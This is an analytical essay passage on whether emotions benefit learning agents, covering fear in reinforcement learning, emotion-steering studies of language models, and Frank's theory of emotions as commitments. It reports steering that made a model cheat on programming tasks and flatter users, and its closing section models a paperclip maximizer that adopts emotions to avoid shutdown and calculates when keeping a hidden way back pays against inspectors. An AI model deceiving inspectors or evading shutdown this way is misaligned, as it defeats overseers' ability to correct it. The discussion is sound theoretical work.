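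Fear can also prevent an agent from acting on what it has learned. Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan (2016), in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, simulated a rat that could press a lever, pull a chain or freeze when a cue warned of a shock. Its Pavlovian response was to freeze, which never prevented the shock. After a red cue, pressing the lever always prevented it, and the rat learned to do so. After a black cue, the best action was to pull the chain, which prevented the shock only one time in five. The rat therefore kept getting shocks even when it chose correctly. As it came to expect worse outcomes, it froze more often and got still more shocks.

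This vicious circle resembles a trapped prior, but the simulated rat registers every outcome correctly. As in Dorfman and Gershman's theory, low control strengthens the Pavlovian response, but the rat still has a little control, which it loses by freezing. An agent that knew the odds would pull the chain every time and avoid a fifth of the shocks.

### Fear and safe exploration

Fear might still be useful if it makes learning less dangerous. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2024) studies this with an agent that must cross a grid. Reaching the goal is worth 1, and each step onto a painful square is worth −0.1. One part of the agent learns from both rewards and punishments, like an ordinary reinforcement learner. A second part, the fear system, learns only about punishments and pushes the agent to withdraw from them.

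The researchers gave the agent 1,000 attempts with each of several weights on fear. Raising the weight to 0.5 reduced the total pain, but the agent took more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures, because it avoided pain so strongly that it lost track of the goal and wandered about. The researchers then made the weight follow a running average of how surprising recent results had been, so fear was strong early on and weaker once the agent knew the grid. This agent was almost as safe as the one with a fixed weight of 0.5, and much more efficient.

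Surprise is only a rough guide to danger, though. One move in ten went astray at random in this grid, so some surprise always remained, and the weight on fear settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero. The researchers also tuned the flexible version separately for each grid. They claim only that some settings make the trade-off milder, and they leave open how an animal would find those settings.

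These simulations support the claim that fear can help a limited learner. They provide much less evidence about whether fear helps when agents have the same information, because Mahajan and colleagues trained the fear system's withdrawal movements before the test, in the same grid, with punishments but no rewards. One of the journal's reviewers objected that a real agent would have to suffer a lot of harm to learn this. The researchers replied that the training stands in for evolution, which is reasonable for animals. But it also gave the agent with fear information about the grid that the ordinary learner lacked. The researchers added that suitable starting values could produce the same movements, but an ordinary learner could have those values too.

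Another reviewer argued that an ordinary learner would probably do as well if it weighted punishments more heavily. The authors agreed that this was possible and said they did not claim the fear system was necessary. They defended it as a separate memory of punishment that later rewards cannot erase. In a T-shaped maze, for example, one arm led to a reward of 0.1, and the other led to a reward of 1 after at least 0.5 of pain. The second arm was slightly better by the agent's own scoring, and an agent without fear chose the two about equally often. An agent with fear preferred the small, painless reward.

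This is an improvement only if pain does harm that the scores leave out, such as injuries that build up until they are fatal. A designer who knew about that harm could include it in the scores. The same reviewer noted that the fear system does not strictly guarantee safety either, because a large enough reward would still lead the agent to its death.

Mahajan and colleagues also tested 28 people in virtual reality. A jellyfish appeared in one of four colours, and the participant either touched it or pulled their hand back. The wrong choice usually led to a painful electric shock, which the right choice usually prevented. During the first half of the experiment, though, two of the colours brought shocks 50% of the time whatever the participant did. Shocks for those colours became controllable in the second half.

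Participants received an average of 89 shocks in 240 trials. Someone who responded at random would have received about 120, and someone who knew the right response to every colour from the start would have received about 66. Participants therefore learned a good deal, but the roughly 23 shocks they received beyond those 66 include ordinary mistakes as well as any effect of fear.

Direct measures of people's choices and reaction times showed no significant fear bias. The evidence comes from model fitting, where a fear weight that changed with uncertainty fit the data better than a fixed one. Uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so a fear that faded with time might produce similar results. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some colours less predictable later.

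In the thesis *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, Mahajan (2025) treats Pavlovian misbehaviour as a flaw to improve on. He proposes a way for the brain's dopamine system to learn several values separately and combine them optimally. A separate memory for threats would still be useful in such a design, but it would not need to push the agent into a choice that was worse overall.

### Emotion in artificial learners

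Engineers began building emotions into learning programs in the late 1990s, partly because of Damasio's work on patients with brain damage. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveyed 52 papers on the subject. Some programs derived their emotions from needs like those of a body, such as maintaining a supply of energy, and others from an appraisal of the situation, such as how new it was. The emotions could affect how the program learned, or show a human user what state it was in.

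The survey concluded that emotion models may make learning more efficient, and it linked them to research on programs that reward themselves for exploring. It also found that the field had no common framework for connecting its many designs. It is now mainly of historical interest because it predates large language models.

Testing whether an emotion improves a program requires at least three versions of it. The first has the emotion and the second does not. The third also lacks the emotion, but has the same extra information and as much tuning as the first. If the first version beats only the second, the emotion helps a limited learner. To show that the emotion contributes something beyond information, the first version must also beat the third. Mahajan and colleagues' simulations compare the first two versions, and their reviewers were in effect asking for a comparison with the third.

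### Emotion representations in language models

Language models have a different kind of inheritance, because they learn from text written by people with emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result was a direction in the model's internal activity for each emotion, such as "happy" or "afraid".

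The researchers could then "steer" the model by adding one of these directions to its internal activity. In one test, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings chess players use. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win about 77% of them after a 212-point rise and about 15% after a 303-point drop.

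Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model agree with users too readily, and steering away from them made it harsher. For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely explained why this was probably coincidence. Steered toward "loving", it encouraged the belief, and steered away from "loving", it rejected the belief more bluntly. Steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat more often on programming tasks, without any visible sign of emotion in what it wrote.

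Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and say that they don't imply any felt experience. They also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The patterns represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, which can be that of a character in a story. The experiments are good evidence that the patterns affect what the model does, but a state can affect behaviour without improving it. On the test of agreeableness, for example, steering in either direction reduced one fault and increased another.

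Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, make the stronger claim that some emotions improve a model's abilities and its safety. They steered a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, along three scales: how positive an emotion is, how intense it is, and how much in control someone feeling it would be. They tested the model on reasoning, programming, writing, resistance to unsafe requests and tasks with many steps. The effects rose and fell along the scales, so more of an emotion was not always better. They compare this pattern to the finding that people perform worst when too calm or too agitated.

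Sun and colleagues compared the best emotional setting with a neutral one, which can exaggerate the gain. Suppose steering has no benefit and only changes which questions the model gets right. If the model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly on average, its score will typically vary by about 3.5 percentage points between settings. The best of 20 independent settings would then beat the average by about 6 points by chance. Better evidence would show the same setting beating the neutral one again on new questions, and also beating an equally large push in a direction unrelated to emotion. The second test is needed because an improvement might come from a side effect such as longer reasoning, which a plain instruction could also produce.

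## Emotions as commitments that others can see

People react to what they think someone *would* do, which they judge partly from the emotions they can see. The no-gain argument overlooks this because it assumes that others react only to what an agent does. People may avoid provoking someone known for a bad temper, so that person rarely has to lose it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this argument in the 1980s in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and the economist Robert Frank based his book *Passions within Reason* (1988) on it. Frank argues that anger, guilt and love benefit people because they make people act against their own interests when the time comes.

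### The stolen briefcase

In Frank's main example, Jones owns a leather briefcase worth $200, and Smith wants it. If Smith steals it and Jones prosecutes, Jones would get the briefcase back and Smith would spend 60 days in jail, but the day in court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has nothing to gain from deterring later thefts.

The tree below gives each man's gain or loss in dollars, assuming that the briefcase is also worth $200 to Smith and that he would pay $100 to avoid each day in jail.

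```
Smith
 ├─ leaves the briefcase ......... Jones 0,     Smith 0
 └─ steals it
      Jones
       ├─ lets it go ............. Jones -200,  Smith +200
       └─ prosecutes ............. Jones -300,  Smith -6,000
```

Solving the game starts with the last choice. After a theft, Jones loses $200 if he lets it go and $300 if he prosecutes, so he lets it go if he weighs only costs. Smith can work this out in advance, so he steals, expecting to gain $200. Jones could threaten to prosecute, but Smith would have no reason to believe him.

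Now suppose that letting the theft go would leave Jones with a resentment as bad as losing another $150. Letting it go would then count as a loss of $350, so Jones would rather prosecute. If Smith knows this, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never has to go to court or feel the resentment. Any resentment as bad as losing more than $100 has the same effect. Frank compares this kind of emotion to a tax on certain behaviour.

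This case challenges the no-gain argument more seriously than an inherited fear of snakes does, because that fear helps an animal only if its beliefs or reasoning fall short. The calm Jones has correct beliefs and calculates perfectly, yet still ends up $200 worse off than the angry one.

If the thief steals anyway, the angry Jones loses $300 and the calm one only $200. His temper therefore pays only if it prevents more than a third of the thefts he would otherwise suffer. Frank also describes the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia who killed one another for more than 35 years. Both families were plainly ready to take revenge, but this did not stop the attacks.

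Guilt can make promises credible, much as anger makes threats credible. Frank asks readers to imagine losing $1,000 in an envelope with their name on it, and to think of someone outside the family who would certainly return it. Most people can name someone, although they would not know if that person had kept such an envelope before. They trust the person because they think anyone like that would feel terrible about keeping the money. Visible guilt can therefore be an asset. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush may expose a lie, but being known to blush helps when others need to trust you.

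Love may work similarly. An article in Prospect magazine contrasts people with a female animal that leaves her wounded mate for a healthy one. Leaving may be sensible for her, but human couples gain in the long run from emotions that keep them together in bad times.

### Seeing, faking and switching off

An emotion can deter others only if they can detect it. Frank describes a political rally in Berkeley where a young man on drugs sat on some steps with a blank expression. An Irish setter came out of the crowd, walked around him and urinated on his back. To deter the dog, the man needed to look like someone who would get angry. Getting angry afterwards would have been too late to keep his shirt dry.

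The emotion must also be hard to fake. Monarch butterflies taste bad, and predators learn to avoid their wing markings. A better-tasting butterfly with similar markings is protected too. Frank gave the viceroy as an example in 1988. Feeding tests that Ritland and Brower published in 1991 showed that viceroys also taste bad, but the reasoning still applies to mimics that are harmless. If mimics could copy the markings perfectly and at no disadvantage, they would multiply until the markings no longer put predators off. Frank expects a similar balance among people. When almost everyone is honest, nobody bothers to check, so cheats do well, but people look more carefully as cheats become common.

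Finally, Jones must be unable to calm down at will. Once the briefcase is gone, he would be $100 better off without his anger, so he would drop it if he could, and Smith could count on that. The anger is therefore useful only if Jones cannot reason himself out of it, even though his reasoning would be correct.

### Whether people can detect the disposition

Researchers usually test this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, two cooperators get $2 each and two defectors get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating therefore costs a player $1 and gives the partner $2.

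*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined six studies, with about 1,370 predictions in total, in which students talked for 10 to 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play this game, and tried to predict their partners' choices. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who then cooperated as for partners who then defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). For example, if players trusted 70% of cooperators, they would trust about 52% of defectors. The results varied a lot between studies, and one of the six found no ability to predict partners' choices.

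People did no better than chance at predicting a partner's choice when they had talked without knowing a game was coming. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted in threes for ten minutes before learning that they would play a game. Of their 206 guesses about how a partner would treat them, 109 were right, and chance would give about 108. Most players expected others to do as they had done. In one analysis that allowed for this, they were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire. The success in the other studies may therefore depend on hearing people make promises about a game they know they will play.

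Facial expressions affect what people believe. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an online experiment in which one player offered a split of a dollar and the other could accept it or destroy the whole dollar. Before the offer, the second player sent a demand with a short video. An angry face raised the average offer when the demand was for 70% of the money, but made no difference when the demand was for half, which was more believable. The angry face belonged to a trained actress, so the experiment also suggests that a skilled performer can get the benefit of anger at will.

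*Credible Threats* (2025) proposes a theory in which communicated threats interact with beliefs and emotions, and can greatly change behaviour in situations where standard analyses predict no effect.

The weakest point in Frank's theory remains the possibility that cheats could fake emotional signals. Manson and colleagues note that any mutation that let cheats produce the signals easily should spread, though an arms race between cheats and sceptics could still leave cooperation common. The economist Jason Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, suggests that cheats may fail mainly because people find them out and they lose their reputations. If so, reputation matters more than the emotional signal, and an agent can protect its reputation by calculation.

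### Contracts and changes to the code

A maximizer can get the benefit of anger without being angry. Jones could sign a contract to pay a stranger $500 if he ever lets a theft go. Letting it go would then cost him $700 in all, so he would prosecute. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work inspired Frank's, gave another example. A kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can promise not to, but would have no incentive to keep that promise once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail.

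These devices fail if the other side doesn't know about them or doubts that they will hold. Smith has to see the contract, expect a court to enforce it, and be sure that Jones can't quietly cancel it. A contract also covers only the wrongs it lists, whereas an angry person can respond to wrongs nobody foresaw.

A machine could cover those too by rewriting its program so that it pursued anyone who wronged it, whatever the expense. If Smith could read the program and knew that the machine couldn't change it back, the new program would deter him as well as fury would. Otherwise he would have only the machine's claim to have changed, which an unchanged machine could also make. A change that Smith can't verify is worse than none, because he steals anyway and the machine then loses $300 instead of $200.

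### Choosing policies instead of single acts

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed another solution in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "straightforward maximizer" takes whatever action is best for it at the time, so it always defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, as long as both do better than if neither cooperated, and defects against everyone else. If players could always tell which type they were facing, two constrained maximizers would get $2 each, while a straightforward maximizer would never get more than $1.

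Gauthier also considered players who can read one another only imperfectly. Suppose a share $r$ of players are constrained. They trust one another with probability $h$ and mistakenly trust a straightforward maximizer with probability $f$. In the version of the game above, the average payoffs are

$$\text{constrained: } 1 + 2rh - [rh + (1-r)f] \qquad \text{straightforward: } 1 + 2rf$$

The constrained player does better only if $h/f$ exceeds $(1+r)/r$. If half the players are constrained, they must trust one another more than three times as often as they trust straightforward players. With the 70% and 52% from the detection studies, the ratio is only about 1.35, and the constrained player gets $1.09 on average while the straightforward player gets $1.52.

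Guilt has the same problem because it also makes people cooperate with partners they wrongly trust. Either disposition might still benefit people among old friends, who may judge each other more accurately, or where cooperation is very productive. If accuracy stayed the same and half the players were constrained, cooperating would have to give the partner about 6.6 times what the cooperator gives up for either to be beneficial.

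Threats can work with much less accurate detection. Smith gains $200 if he gets away with the theft and loses the equivalent of $6,000 if he doesn't, so a chance of prosecution just above 3% is enough to deter him. So if one owner in ten were vengeful and thieves couldn't tell which, they would leave every briefcase alone, and calm owners would get the same protection as vengeful ones.

In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, an agent makes every decision by comparing whole policies from the standpoint it had before it learned which situation it was in, and then carrying out the best one. Suppose a machine in Jones's position expects thieves to predict its policy. It would lose $200 if its policy were to let thefts go and nothing if its policy were to always prosecute, so it adopts the policy of prosecuting. If someone steals from it anyway, it prosecutes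 without resentment, although letting the theft go would save it $100. When thieves predict imperfectly, the policy saves money if it prevents more than a third of the thefts, as Jones's anger does.

The no-gain argument assumes that the maximizer follows the best policy, so it suits an agent that sticks to a policy better than one that reconsiders at every step. If thieves respond to the machine's policy, the machine can do as well as an angry owner. But if they can't tell a machine that will always prosecute from one that is bluffing, the best it can do is let thefts go and lose $200 each time. A person whose red face convinces Smith would then do better than the machine.

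A machine can't easily solve this by showing a red face, because its designers can give it any expression they like. But people may be slow to realize this. Manson and colleagues describe an experiment by DeSteno and others in which people expected a humanoid robot to be less generous when it crossed its arms, leaned back and touched its face and hands than when it made other gestures. Until people learn to ignore such displays, a machine could profit from the appearance of emotion alone.

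### A paperclip maximizer under inspection

If people could inspect the machine's workings, it might benefit from having an actual emotion. A commenter in the 2013 discussion between Yudkowsky and Pearce pointed out that a paperclip maximizer facing powerful humans might make itself more like them so that they would let it keep making paperclips. It could give itself joy and pain, both inseparably tied to paperclips. If the humans were not careful enough, it could also leave itself a hidden desire to change back at a convenient moment.

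Suppose the inspectors would probably shut down a machine without feelings, and that having feelings would use up a tenth of the machine's resources.

| Option | Chance that inspectors let it run | Paperclips if it runs | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as it is | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Adopt joy and pain | 80% | 900,000 | 720,000 |
| Adopt them with a hidden way back, which inspectors find half the time | 40% | almost 1,000,000 | almost 400,000 |

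The paperclip maximizer would adopt the feelings and keep them. It accepts joy and pain because they lead to more paperclips, just as the titanium-cube machine refused happiness because it would have led to fewer cubes. But if the inspectors found fewer than about one in ten hidden ways to undo the change, the maximizer would get more paperclips by cheating and keeping one.

Joy and pain about paperclips might not reassure the inspectors, since a machine that suffers without paperclips could be just as dangerous as one that doesn't. Guilt about harming people would reassure them more if it reliably restrained the machine. The inspectors could check whether it did by studying its effects, without knowing whether the machine feels anything. If a plain rule in the program restrained the machine equally well, it would need guilt only if the inspectors insisted on an emotion.

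The example limits the no-gain argument but doesn't refute it. According to that argument, an agent without affect could follow the same policy as an agent with it and get the same results. This is false when inspectors treat the two differently, and affect then does raise the expected number of paperclips. But the machine works this out from its beliefs about the inspectors and needs no emotions to do so. It would paint itself green for the same reason if the inspectors approved only green machines.
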